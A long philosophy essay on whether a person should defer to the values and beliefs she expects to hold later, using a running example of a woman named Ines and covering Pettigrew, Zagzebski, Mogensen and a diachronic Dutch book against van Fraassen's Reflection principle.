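# Whether to defer to one's future judgments, and whether one can rationally commit to one's present values

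## What it means to defer to one's future judgments

To defer to one's future judgments is to adopt a view now because one expects to hold it later. Epistemologists ask whether a person who learns what she will believe in a year should change what she believes today. Decision theorists and moral philosophers ask a similar question about what people care about. The classic case is Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' songs would change what he wanted. Foley (2001), in *Future Opinion and Current Opinion*, treats his predicament as an instance of the general problem of how to take future wants and values into account when deciding what to do now.

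Most people meet the problem in a milder form. Ines, for example, is twenty-five. She favours steep taxes on inheritance and thinks it is a moral mistake to put one's own children far ahead of strangers. But she has watched her parents' friends grow older, and she expects that at fifty she will vote differently and put her own children first. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) calls this drift from left to right a "dreary safari", borrowing the playwright Alan Bennett's phrase, and adds that some people move from right to left.

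Ines may be unusual in foreseeing the change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people between 18 and 68. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot in the past and would change relatively little in the future. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relies on people's memories of their former selves rather than data on actual change, so some of the gap could come from people exaggerating how different they used to be.

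### Evidence, interest and control

Suppose an aunt leaves Ines some money, and Ines is deciding whether to give it to a malaria charity or save it. She is fairly sure that at fifty she would rather have it for her children. This expectation can bear on her choice in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A future judgment can be evidence. By fifty, Ines will have seen more of how taxes work and what raising a child involves, and her opinion then may be a better guide to what is true or right than her opinion now. If so, the older Ines is like a well-informed adviser. Her opinion counts to the extent that she is reliable, and the opinion of a stranger with the same record would count just as much.

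A future judgment can also indicate an interest, since the older Ines will have wants that the choice will satisfy or frustrate. Ines can take these wants into account even if she is convinced they are misguided, much as someone buying a present for a friend who loves opera considers that taste without having to share it. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self owes the future selves' values some weight because its decisions affect them, though it may perhaps give its own values a bit more.

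In the same post, Pettigrew also writes that the current self controls the collective's decisions and will at some point pass that control on. If the money is still in the account in twenty-five years, the older Ines will decide where it goes, even if she is unwise and nobody owes her anything. The younger Ines can treat that as a forecast and plan around it.

A person can plan around a future judgment by precommitting, which means arranging now to stop her later self from acting on it. Ulysses did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast. In Pettigrew's example, someone would like to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once she logs on, she will want thirty. She ranks five minutes best, staying off altogether second and thirty minutes last. If she is realistic, she stays off, because she can predict that she won't stop after five minutes. But if she first installs an app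 that logs her out after five minutes, she gets the outcome she likes best, though she has to pay for the app. She treats her later wish for thirty minutes only as something to predict, not as wise or even worth satisfying.

Precommitment seems harder to defend when the later wish is a settled one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he can never reverse the decision. Fernando wants to opt in, but he knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. That later wish will be an ordinary preference rather than a passing urge, and he will be bound by a decision he no longer agrees with.

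### Giving a view weight and letting it take over

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. With credences, we can say precisely how a later opinion could change a present one, and we can see that deference is only one possibility.

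A case that Pettigrew takes from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec illustrates this. Ten people judge a series of hypotheses from the same evidence, each by a different method. Every time, nine agree and are right, one dissents, and nobody can predict who the dissenter will be. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time, so when you judge that a hypothesis is true, your credence is 0.9. You then ask one of the others, chosen at random, and she disagrees. If you are in the majority (probability 0.9), only one of the nine others disagrees with you, so the chance of picking her was 1/9. If you are the dissenter (probability 0.1), all nine disagree with you, so you were certain to pick someone who did. Since 0.9 × 1/9 and 0.1 × 1 both equal 0.1, the two possibilities are equally likely given her disagreement, and your credence should fall to 0.5. If she had agreed, you would have known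 that you were in the majority, and your credence should have risen to 1.

Pettigrew then suggests replacing the nine others with nine of your future selves, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Learning what a future self thinks moves you halfway toward her opinion in one case and past the opinion you both held in the other. You don't adopt her credence in either case, even though you have given her opinion all the weight it deserves.

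Deference requires more than this. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a strict account of treating someone as an authority on what to believe, modeled on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book, she holds that the authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", which she calls preemption. The reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. This view is appealing in Ines's case if the older Ines will remember everything the younger one now has in mind, because her verdict will already have taken the younger one's reasons into account, and adding them again would count them twice. But the argument fails if she will have forgotten half of them. Zagzebski's critics doubt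 that replacement can be a general rule, and *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

Authority can also have a wider sense, more useful here, in which it is the standing of a view to count in one's present deliberation. This standing can be partial, and further facts can defeat it. *Reflection, Disagreement, and Context* (Hinchman 2012) distinguishes a later view that has this standing from one that a person merely foresees. In Hinchman's terms, you "project" into a future perspective when you treat it as imposing obligations on your deliberation now. Suppose you conclude on Friday, from a vague memory, that your bank is open on Saturdays. You also expect that, once you have concluded this, an eccentric courier will press an offer on you that makes it matter a great deal whether you are right.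 Your memory will not be good enough then, and Hinchman argues that expecting this already raises the standard you have to meet. If you instead expect the courier only to rattle you into a doubt that you regard as neurotic, you can predict the doubt and still keep your belief.

### Four causes of a change of view

Whether a later view has authority depends a good deal on how the person will have come by it.

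The case for deferring to one's later judgment is strongest when that judgment will draw on new evidence. At forty, Ines may have fifteen more years of figures on what inheritance taxes raise and who pays them. Her later judgment would then rest on those figures as well as what she knows now. This idea underlies Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, according to which present credence should match the credence one expects to have later. But Briggs (2009) argues in *Distorted Reflection* that a person must fully obey the principle only if she is certain that she will respond rationally to true evidence.

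Further reflection can change a view without any new facts. Ines might notice that she attributes other people's wealth to luck but her own exam results to merit, and spend some years resolving this. If her later view removes a real inconsistency, that counts in its favor. But thinking for longer does not always improve a view. Pettigrew describes an investor whose evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47, and who drifts from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. The second credence is as reasonable as the first, but no better informed. Pettigrew raises a further difficulty about values. If a person's values are already consistent, would we use the old values or the new ones to judge whether reflection had improved them?

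Impairment is a change of view caused by something that makes judgment worse. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will be confident that she is floating in outer space, and Pettigrew says that she should not raise her credence in it now. The story of Ulysses, who foresees a period of dysfunction, is another example, and van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' examples against Reflection mainly resembled it. Impairment can make a later view worthless as evidence without settling whether that view bears on the person's interests. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, discusses people whose dementia has weakened their connection to things that used to matter to them, and asks whether those who choose on their behalf should be guided by the person's former values or present perspective. Few people would ask a patient with late-stage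 dementia for advice about how to live, but what she enjoys now may still matter a great deal to how others should treat her.

The remaining cause is brute value change, which is neither a response to reasons nor an impairment of reasoning. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job with the local council. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and she knows that people's values tend to shift to fit their work. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more because she will spend her days among people who value it. The change will not require an argument for conformity or any impairment of her reasoning.

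In real cases, we are not told why our judgments will change. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a PhD at a university where all the professors are voluntarists about belief (roughly, they think the will has a proper part in what one believes). She is 90% confident that studying there would make her a theist. She could think it would ruin her standards, teach her to recognise evidence she now misses, or do some of each, and how far she should move towards theism today depends on which it is. Ines is in a similar position. Some of the views she expects to hold at fifty will come from experience, but she suspects that others will come from having a mortgage.

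### Whether values can be mistaken

A person's later belief about tax revenue is right or wrong as a matter of fact. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of later values, and much of the disagreement over deference follows from this dispute.

Realists about value hold that there are facts about what is worth caring about, so a later judgment can be more accurate than an earlier one. In the version Pettigrew examines, which he calls objectivism, how much a person values an outcome is her best estimate of how valuable it really is. His example is Effie, who at twenty is indifferent between joining the army and remaining a civilian. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is worth 9 and that it is worth 1, and she puts a civilian's life at 5 either way. Her estimate for the army is therefore 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. By thirty she will be 90% sure of one answer or the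 other, but she has no idea which, so her estimate will be either 8.2 or 1.8. Those average to 5, her present estimate. Since that estimate already takes into account everything she can now foresee about her later ones, she has no conflict between her present and future selves to resolve.

On an agent-relative view, which Pettigrew calls subjectivism, no standard outside the agent makes their values correct or incorrect. The figures 8.2 and 1.8 then measure how much two possible women would care about soldiering, rather than estimate an independent value, and neither woman is closer to the truth than the other.

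Pettigrew illustrates the difference with a point about fairness. Suppose you are deciding for a group whose members want the same things but hold different beliefs. You hear everyone out, revise your own credences in light of what they say, and act on the result. A member might think you reached the wrong answer, but she could not say you had treated her unjustly, since you were all after the truth and you used her opinion as best you could. If the members want different things, however, and you hear them out but then act on your own wants, they do have a complaint. On the agent-relative view, Ines's future selves are like this second group, because she can learn all about what they will value and still not give those values the weight they are owed.

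So a realist can treat Ines's later moral views as evidence, and has to ask how good that evidence is. Someone who takes the agent-relative view can still learn from the older Ines about taxes and children, but on the question of what ultimately matters to her, the only remaining reasons to defer are interest and control.

Both positions have problems. Pettigrew rejects objectivism because it requires too many facts about value, such as whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and how much better. He grants that most people accept some facts about value, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. His objection therefore applies most strongly to the idea of a single complete scale. A more modest realist could hold that Ines may be wrong about what she owes to strangers while denying that anyone is wrong about physics and bands. On the agent-relative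 view, it is hard to say how fearing that she will become a worse person would differ from fearing that she will become someone she would now dislike.

### The two questions

Some philosophers say that a person must grant her later judgments at least a little authority, because reasoning itself relies on judgments made at other times and she would lose too much by giving them no weight. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues more generally that we can work out how far to trust our past and future opinions by starting from the trust we reasonably place in our present ones.

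The other question is whether one can rationally commit to one's present values. One could do this by precommitment, as Fernando might, by a resolution, or by acting to keep one's goals as they are, which writers on artificial agents call goal preservation. Answering the question about authority does not settle this one. Ines could decide that her fifty-year-old self will probably be the better judge of politics and still put the aunt's money out of that self's reach, because she thinks comfort will have made her selfish. She could also give her later judgment no credit and still decline to bind her older self, who will have to live with the result.

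## A thinker who gives her later judgments no weight

Suppose Ines decides to give no weight now to what she will think at fifty. She has no particular reason to expect that she will go wrong, but she holds that a judgment she isn't making today has no bearing on what she should think today. Some philosophers believe that this policy is untenable for anyone.

The argument begins with default self-trust, which means relying on one's own faculties without first having evidence that they are reliable. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), and Foley, in his book on intellectual trust, both start from it to work out whom else to trust. According to Andreas Mogensen's *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, both assume that we must either accept default self-trust or concede to the sceptic. Mogensen uses "trust" in a thin sense, in which a person trusts her memory if she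 relies on it, whether or not she feels optimistic about it.

### An argument from cost

For a person's own later judgments, the argument has five steps.

1. A thinker cannot certify any of her faculties without using some faculty.
2. Her present conclusions rest on reasoning that she did at other times.
3. If she trusts only what she judges at this instant, she has almost nothing to reason with.
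4. Nothing principled separates today's judgment from tomorrow's.
5. So she should give her later judgments some weight by default, and withhold it only when she has a reason to.

Ines could check her memory against an old diary, but she would need her eyes to read it and her memory to recognise the handwriting as hers. Philosophers call this reliance on the faculty being tested epistemic circularity. It has a more exact counterpart in results that limit how far a formal reasoner can establish its own reliability. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, says that a reflective person wants her beliefs to fit the world and also to fit one another. Because of the circularity, she can test whether her beliefs fit the world only by checking whether they and her other mental states fit together.

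Moral reasoning has the same problem. In his Tanner Lectures, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) describes reasoning as stringing intuitions together. We rely on intuitions for our starting points and for judging what follows immediately from what. If Ines argues from the unfairness of luck to a tax on inheritance, the unfairness has to strike her as obvious, and so does each step of the argument. Gibbard thinks that science, too, rests on intuitions about when evidence justifies a conclusion. He also admits that it is hard to see why we should trust moral intuitions, since a biological account of our species explains why we ask moral questions without giving us any power to detect moral truths.

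Ines's opinion of inheritance taxes took her several years to form. She read about them, lost an argument with a cousin, and once spent a weekend estimating how much a higher rate would raise. She can't repeat all of this each time the subject comes up, so she relies on her memory of what she concluded. Even in a short calculation, she reaches the last line trusting that she got the first one right. If only her judgments at this second counted, she would have only what she can hold in her head at once, perhaps a sentence or two. Foley remarks that any remotely normal life requires self-trust, and in this case that seems, if anything, to understate her need for it.

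But these examples all involve past judgments, and Ines could perhaps rely on those while giving no weight to her future ones. When she is fifty, her judgment at fifty will be her present judgment, and she can rely on it then. It isn't obvious that she loses anything by ignoring it until then.

A thinker who gives her later judgments no weight has no reason to do anything now for the sake of judging better later. She has no reason to sleep on a decision, to spend two years studying a question before acting on it, or to keep an option open in case she changes her mind. She could still start a long proof, and each later self could continue from the notes, but at the outset she would have no grounds for expecting the finished proof to be worth more than her first guess. This is a serious loss, but losing her past judgments would be worse, because she could not think at all without them.

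Zagzebski connects belief to the future more tightly. She argues that because of circularity, we never get a final verdict on whether a belief is true, so our only test is whether it survives conscientious reflection, now and later. To believe something is then to make "a bet on our future reasons for belief". If she is right, Ines has given her later reflection a role simply by having beliefs. But the bet is on *conscientious* reflection, so Ines could accept all this and still insist that if she changes her mind about her children and strangers, she won't have been reflecting conscientiously.

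So a good deal depends on the claim that there is no principled difference between today's judgment and tomorrow's. In support of this claim, Ines gives Wednesday's judgment no weight on Tuesday and full weight on Wednesday, although she has learned nothing about its quality. The obvious reply is that she follows the same rule on both days, "rely on what you judge now". To decide between these positions, we need a reason to think that the present does or does not matter to what one should believe.

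### From oneself to other people

Gibbard and Foley were mainly concerned with trust between people. As Mogensen describes Foley's view, self-trust extends to other people for empirical reasons. We depend on testimony from infancy, so our most basic concepts and assumptions come from others. Foley notes in *Universal Intellectual Trust* (2012) that we routinely ask other people whether it is raining, where the nearest hospital is and which side of the road to drive on. If Ines trusts her own mind, which other people did so much to shape, it is awkward for her to give no credit to theirs. The same goes for people whose faculties work much like hers or who grew up in similar surroundings. Frederick Schmitt later named this the Parity Argument.

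These considerations apply with even more force to the older Ines, who will have had the same parents and schooling and will remember at least some of what the younger Ines knows. But they also limit the Parity Argument. If similarity is the reason for trust, disagreement weakens that reason, because it is evidence of dissimilarity. Mogensen concludes that Foley's version leaves people fairly free to stand by their own opinions. This is a problem for Ines, because she needs guidance only about the later judgments that will differ from her present ones, and those are the ones the argument gives her the least reason to trust.

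Elizabeth Fricker rejects the presumption altogether. In *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, she argues that we must learn by observation which people to trust and in what circumstances. If we extended this view to future selves, Ines would need something like a track record. She has one of a sort in her changes of mind between fifteen and twenty-five. Most of them look like improvements to her, but she is judging them by the standards she ended up with.

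Mogensen instead tries to strengthen the argument for trust. He considers only moral intuitions, the states we are in when a moral verdict strikes us as true without our having explicitly reasoned to it. We rely on our own intuitions without evidence that they are reliable. He argues that there can be no basic difference in standing between one person's intuitions and another's, so we must rely on other people's in the same way, whether or not we have found those people to be like us. All else being equal, knowing that someone has a certain intuition gives Ines as much initial justification for believing its content as having the intuition herself would.

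This has a consequence for what Mogensen calls brute conflicts, in which two people disagree although neither is ignorant of a relevant fact or reasoning badly. Each should suspend judgment, unless she has some independent reason to hold her belief or to think the other person is more likely to be mistaken. To reach this result, Mogensen first has to show that a person can't favour her present intuitions over those she has at other times.

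### Conflicting intuitions in one person

Ralph Wedgwood comes close to defending the thinker who gives her later judgments no weight. On his view, as Mogensen presents it, I may form a moral belief directly from an intuition I have now, without any further reason to think the intuition reliable. I can't do this with your intuition. At most I can believe that you have it, and then I need some reason to think your intuitions are reliable. The same is true of the intuitions I will have next year. So Wedgwood has a principled way to separate today's judgment from tomorrow's, based on the difference between having an intuition and knowing that somebody has, had or will have one, rather than on dates or personal identity.

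Mogensen's counterexample, Dancing Intuitions, uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track that loops back toward them. One person is standing on the side track, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. Mogensen imagines reading the case carefully and finding that diverting the trolley seems permissible. He goes out for a cigarette and forgets about trolleys, then rereads the case just as carefully and finds that diverting the trolley now seems wrong. On Wedgwood's view, he may side with the second intuition because it is the one he currently has. Mogensen thinks he should suspend judgment, since he has no independent reason to prefer either intuition.

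A referee suggested that the break might have given his mind time to work on the problem unconsciously, which would make the second intuition better. Mogensen answers by stipulating that he knows this didn't happen. A harder objection is that the flip shows his intuitions are unreliable, so he should suspend judgment without giving the earlier one any weight. But if the flip discredited his way of judging such cases, he should also doubt his intuitions about other trolley problems, and the doubt seems to be limited to the Loop Case. Besides, when two people have opposite intuitions, at most one of them is right, so this reasoning would create a problem for Wedgwood whenever anyone disagreed with him.

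Mogensen therefore proposes that, all else being equal, a moral intuition gives a person equally strong initial justification whether she knows that she has it now, had it in the past or will have it in the future. His example involves a past intuition, but it can easily be adapted to a future one. Suppose he knows before he goes outside to smoke that he will come back with the opposite view, and that the change will be just as arbitrary. If he should be undecided after the cigarette, it is hard to see why he should be confident beforehand.

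Wedgwood imagines learning that he will one day have the intuition that police who torture suspects show an admirable tough-mindedness. He says this information would by itself make it rational to expect his moral sense to deteriorate. Mogensen agrees that Wedgwood may dismiss the later intuition, but gives a different reason, following an approach of David Christensen's. Wedgwood knows nothing about how he will come to hold the view, but he does know that either his present self or his later self must be badly mistaken. Because he knows a good deal about his present condition, he can rule out obvious sources of bias in himself now. He can't rule them out for his later self, so his later self is more likely to be the mistaken one.

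This explanation doesn't assume that the present view is correct, but it still favors the present self. Everyone knows more about her current state than her future one, so whenever a disagreement is severe enough to show that somebody's judgment has failed, she will presume that the later self is at fault. Someone who is already prejudiced could reason the same way, and Zagzebski warns that self-deception can lead us to misjudge how conscientious we are. But the reasoning applies only where a serious fault is the natural explanation, and that doesn't seem true of Ines's expected drift on inheritance, since sensible people hold both views.

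To extend the result to other people, Mogensen adapts a thought experiment from Derek Parfit. A fatally injured man knows that surgeons will transplant half of his brain, and that the recipient will have the intuition that diverting the trolley in the Loop Case is permissible. He doesn't know whether the surgeons will also succeed in transplanting the other half into someone else. On one common theory, he survives if there is a single recipient, but not if there are two. If only his own future intuitions gave him a reason, he would lose that reason on learning that the second transplant had succeeded, even if both recipients were going to have the same intuition. Mogensen finds this bizarre.

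Perhaps what matters is psychological connection, such as shared memories and character, rather than strict identity. That would suit Ines, who will presumably be more closely connected to her older self than to anyone else. Mogensen objects that on the broad accounts of connection he finds plausible, believing what someone tells you also connects you to them a little. A listener who started accepting a speaker's claims without justification would then become more connected to the speaker with each claim she accepted, and so more justified in accepting the rest.

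If Mogensen is right, Ines must give her later moral intuitions some weight, but no extra weight for being hers. The intuitions of a stranger who is fifty today and puts his own children first deserve the same weight, and so do those of a fifty-year-old who still thinks as she does now. Michael Huemer disagrees in theory. In *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, he holds that the correct view is fundamentally agent-centred, so my having an intuition can affect what I should believe in a way that your having it does not. But he adds that in practice people should mostly behave much as they would if this difference didn't exist.

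### Needing to trust and being right to trust

Ines can't think without relying on judgments made at other times, but that doesn't make those judgments reliable. Similarly, a sailor whose only chart is eighty years old has to steer by it, but it may still be wrong about where the rocks are. Does the argument from this dependence give us any reason to trust such judgments, or does it show only that we can't avoid relying on them?

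Zagzebski agrees with two of her commentators, Pritchard and Ryan, that she has not refuted radical scepticism. She claims only that trusting oneself is a more rational response to circularity than becoming a sceptic. Another commentator, Matthew Benton, questions even that. Zagzebski says that being rational is, roughly, doing a better job of what we do anyway. But a reflective person wants a complete justification for her beliefs and discovers that she can't have one. Benton asks why she wouldn't be doing a better job if she trusted herself less, or if she kept trusting herself and put up with the conflict.

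Zagzebski grants that a rational person may go on wanting a justification she knows she will never get. She defends reflective trust by saying that it lets the person manage her mind as before, with a more realistic idea of what she can expect. This is a good reason to carry on, but it concerns what a mind needs to function, and a mind could function well enough while being wrong about a great deal.

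The argument works better as a defence of a permission. Nobody could follow a rule against using one's faculties before having evidence that they are reliable, so it can't be irrational to use them without that evidence. This permission doesn't supply a belief that the faculties are reliable, and it is hardest to deny where we have no alternative to using them. Ines can't do without memory, and she can't plan much if she thinks her conclusions next week will be worthless. But she could live perfectly well without giving any weight now to what she will think about inheritance at fifty. The less she needs a later judgment, the more the case for giving it weight depends on Mogensen's argument about parity, and the less it depends on the difficulty of doing without that judgment.

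### Weight without deference

Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows only that she should give her later judgments default weight. This falls well short of deference, since other reasons can outweigh or defeat that weight.

In her account of trust in other people, Zagzebski distinguishes giving weight to another person's belief from deferring to it. She thinks another person's belief always gives me some reason to share it, and a stronger reason if the person is conscientious. That reason may be easy to defeat. Before I let the belief preempt my own reasons, I must judge conscientiously that I will do better by adopting it than by working the question out myself. "Doing better" can mean being more likely to reach the truth or, on her alternative test, to form a belief that will survive my own reflection.

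Charity Anderson, another of the commentators, worries that a reason so easily defeated will rarely change what anyone believes. Zagzebski replies that the starting attitude still matters, just as it matters whether we presume people innocent or require them to prove their innocence. Ines would begin by assuming that her older self may have a point, and she would need a reason to set it aside, though she might quickly find one if she remembers the mortgage.

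Some later judgments may still deserve deference. *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* argues that our future selves answer moral questions more reliably than we do when they have prepared through various epistemic activities. If Ines plans to spend a year reading about inheritance and arguing with people who disagree with her, she has some reason to defer to her judgment at the end of it. Simply turning fifty would not count as preparation. The paper also argues that moral philosophers have even greater advantages, and that these extend to moral matters more generally. Anyone willing to defer to a well-prepared future self therefore has to explain why she doesn't defer to moral philosophers now.

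### Refusing only on a few matters

Ines could give her later judgment no weight on whether her own children matter more than strangers, but trust it about revenue, what money does for children and almost everything else. She would keep her memory, her arithmetic and her reasons for studying things before she acts. This selective refusal avoids nearly all the disadvantages of the extreme case, in which a thinker gives no weight to any of her later judgments.

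Zagzebski allows for something similar. She writes that each person has to decide "where she will hold the line" and where to accept that she may have to give up a belief. She also thinks we can sometimes be confident that the future will not overturn our present beliefs, especially moral and religious beliefs and those tied to personal commitments. Ines lacks that confidence because she expects to change her mind. Zagzebski's remark that to some extent we decide what our future self will be suits Ines better. Holding the line would then be partly a decision about whom to become, and making that decision would not be evidence that her belief is true.

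Robert Pasnau offers a different defence. He suggests that self-trust is valuable in itself, so a person may stand firm in a disagreement without any independent reason to think she is more likely to be right. He considers self-trust especially important on moral questions and others central to a person's identity. But Mogensen notes that Pasnau does not say whether the self in question extends over time. If it does, Ines would have as much reason to trust her judgment at fifty as her judgment at twenty-five.

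There may be a better reason to single out moral judgments. If the older Ines gets worse at arithmetic, she will eventually notice from her bank balance. If she becomes selfish, she may never find out, particularly if her friends have become selfish too. Errors about value tend to be harder to detect than errors about money, so a person might sensibly be more cautious about trusting her later moral judgments. But this does not obviously justify giving them no weight, because the younger Ines is no better placed to notice her own errors.

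Another difficulty with selective refusal is that it is hard to say what a core value includes. Ines believes that parents have no special claim to pass on what they earned, a view that is partly about fairness, partly about how families work, and partly about why people save. If she protects only the part about fairness from revision, new views about families could lead her to the conclusion she wanted to rule out. If she protects all of it, she is refusing to defer on much more than one value.

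Her own past raises the other difficulty. Suppose that at fifteen Ines was sure that loyalty to a friend came before everything, including telling the truth about who had started a fire. She now thinks this was badly wrong, so she believes that a later judgment corrected an earlier one on a core value. But at fifteen she could have put loyalty on a list of protected values and given no weight to anything she would later think about it, and her reasons would have sounded much like the ones she gives today. If she wants to refuse all such corrections from now on, she has to explain why the values she holds at twenty-five, unlike those she held at fifteen, should be protected from them.

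She might have a reason to give this particular later judgment less weight, and default trust allows for such reasons. Perhaps she has thought hard about strangers and her own children, whereas she had never thought about loyalty. Or she may know that comfort will cause the coming change, while the last one came from seeing somebody get hurt.

### How much risk of corruption to accept

The choice then depends on how much better her later judgment is likely to be and how likely it is to be corrupted. Ines can send the aunt's money to the malaria charity this week, or she can leave it in the bank for a few years and decide after further reflection. If she acts on today's view, she has, to use invented numbers, a 0.6 probability of doing the right thing. If she waits and nothing corrupts her in the meantime, the probability rises to 0.8. But there is a probability *c* that comfort or vanity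 corrupts her first, in which case she spends the money on a kitchen and it achieves nothing.

Count the right outcome as 1 and anything else as 0. Acting today is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *c*), because she gets the benefit of reflection only if she stays uncorrupted. Waiting is better when

0.8 × (1 − *c*) > 0.6,

which means that 1 − *c* must be greater than 0.75, and *c* must be below 0.25. With a 10% chance of corruption, waiting is worth 0.72 and she should wait. With a 40% chance it is worth only 0.48, and she should send the money now.

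A thinker who gives her later judgments no weight can't make use of the 0.8. She sends the money this week even if *c* is zero, when waiting would raise her chance of getting it right by 0.2. Once *c* passes 0.25, her policy does her no harm here, because a more trusting person would also send the money this week.

The threshold depends on the other numbers. If reflection would raise her chance of being right only from 0.6 to 0.65, waiting is worthwhile only when *c* is below about 0.08. The threshold also drops if a corrupted self would do harm rather than nothing. If reflection would still raise her chance to 0.8, but corruption would lead her to do something as bad as the right choice is good, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *c*) − *c*, and *c* has to be below 1/9.

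Ines may also learn something about *c* from what her later self will think. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, a corrupted self always gets it wrong, and the younger and older Ines otherwise make their mistakes independently. She starts with *c* at 0.1 and then learns that her older self will disagree with her. The probability that today's view is right and the later one wrong is 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168, and the probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.288. Given the disagreement, her older self is still more likely to be right, with a probability of about 0.63, and the chance that her older self is corrupt has risen only from 0.1 to about 0.13.

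Torture is different because Ines thinks it is an easy question. Suppose she would be right about it 99% of the time, both now and at fifty if nothing has corrupted her. If she learns that she will disagree at fifty, the probability of corruption rises from 0.1 to about 0.85. This agrees with Wedgwood's verdict and shows why he could be right about torture but wrong about inheritance. Unlike Mogensen's explanation, however, it relies on her present confidence. If that confidence comes from prejudice, the same calculation will lead her to dismiss the judgment of an older self who has outgrown the prejudice.

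These numbers are all probabilities of being right, so using them assumes a standard of rightness that is independent of both selves. A realist about value can accept that, but Gibbard can do so less easily. He holds that thinking about what one ought to do is something like planning, and that a complete natural history of a person would include the conclusions she reached but no fact about whether they were correct. Ines could still say that her later judgment is more likely to be right, but that would itself be a normative judgment she makes at twenty-five.

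On the agent-relative view, we have to specify whether the 0.6 and the 0.8 refer to the younger or the older Ines's values. If they refer to the younger Ines's values, an older Ines who leaves the money to her children is making a mistake, however carefully she has thought. If they refer to the older Ines's values, the gift to the malaria charity may be a mistake, even if it saves as many lives as she hoped.

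## A bettor who knows a drug will change her beliefs

Ines's belief about whether she can fly will be right or wrong, whichever values she should go by. The most exact arguments about deference concern factual beliefs like this one, because we can put a number on how confident someone is in such a belief and treat that number as a price at which she would bet.

Van Fraassen gave his principle of Reflection an exact form in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Let P₀ stand for a person's credences today and P₁ for her credences at some later time. For any claim A and any number r, Reflection requires that

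P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". Today, Ines should be 70% confident of rain at the weekend on the supposition that she will be 70% confident of it tomorrow. The principle also applies when she doesn't know what she will think. If she thinks her confidence tomorrow is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, her confidence today should be 70%, the average of the two.

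Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money. He also had a more general reason for holding the principle, which, according to *Reflections on Reflection* (1994), was central to his voluntarism, the view that someone who states a credence makes a commitment and doesn't merely describe herself. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen illustrates the difference by imagining that he proposes marriage. The woman replies that she fully intends to marry him, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing beyond the person's control gets in the way. She may be right about the figure, but he has reason to worry because she is talking about her intention as if it were somebody else's. A person who expects her later opinions to be unreliable treats her beliefs in a similar way.

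### Three bets

*Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen 1991) gives the best-known case against Reflection. An imaginary drug, LSQ, makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose Ines has just finished a drink and is 90% confident that it contained LSQ, which takes effect overnight. Let E be the claim "tomorrow my credence that I can fly is 0.99", so that P₀(E) = 0.9. Her credence today that she can fly, given E, is 0.01.

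Reflection requires that conditional credence to be 0.99. If her credence tomorrow would be 0.01 after a harmless drink, her expected credence is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so to obey Reflection she would have to leave the party about 89% confident that she can fly.

A bookmaker who knows no more than Ines does now offers her three bets.

1. Today she sells him, for 0.01, a ticket that pays 1 if she can fly. If E turns out to be false, the sale is void and he gets his 0.01 back.
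2. Today she pays him 0.882 for a ticket that pays 0.98 if E is true.
3. Tomorrow, if E is true, she buys back the first ticket's equivalent for 0.99: it pays 1 if she can fly.

She considers each bet fair when he offers it. The first price matches her credence that she can fly given E. The second price is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. By the time she considers the third bet, she will be 99% confident that the ticket will pay. Her gains and losses are as follows.

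| | E is true and she can fly | E is true and she can't fly | E is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket she sells today | −0.99 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Ticket on E | +0.098 | +0.098 | −0.882 |
| Ticket she buys tomorrow | +0.01 | −0.99 | no bet |
| Total | −0.882 | −0.882 | −0.882 |

She loses 0.882 whatever happens. This is a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets offered at different times that together guarantee a loss, though the agent considers each one fair when it is offered. In Briggs's general formula, the bookmaker wins P₀(E) × (r − n), where n is her present credence given E and r is the credence that E attributes to her tomorrow. Here that is 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.01). If n is larger than r, he takes the other side of every bet. He can therefore guarantee a profit whenever n and r differ, and Reflection requires them to be equal. A foreseen change of preference can cost a person money in much the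 same way, and Reflection has a counterpart for desires.

### Where the loss comes from

Suppose the bookmaker skips today's bets and offers only the third one tomorrow. There is a 0.9 probability that Ines will pay 0.99 for a ticket she now thinks is worth 0.01. Her expected loss is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, exactly what she loses in the full scheme.

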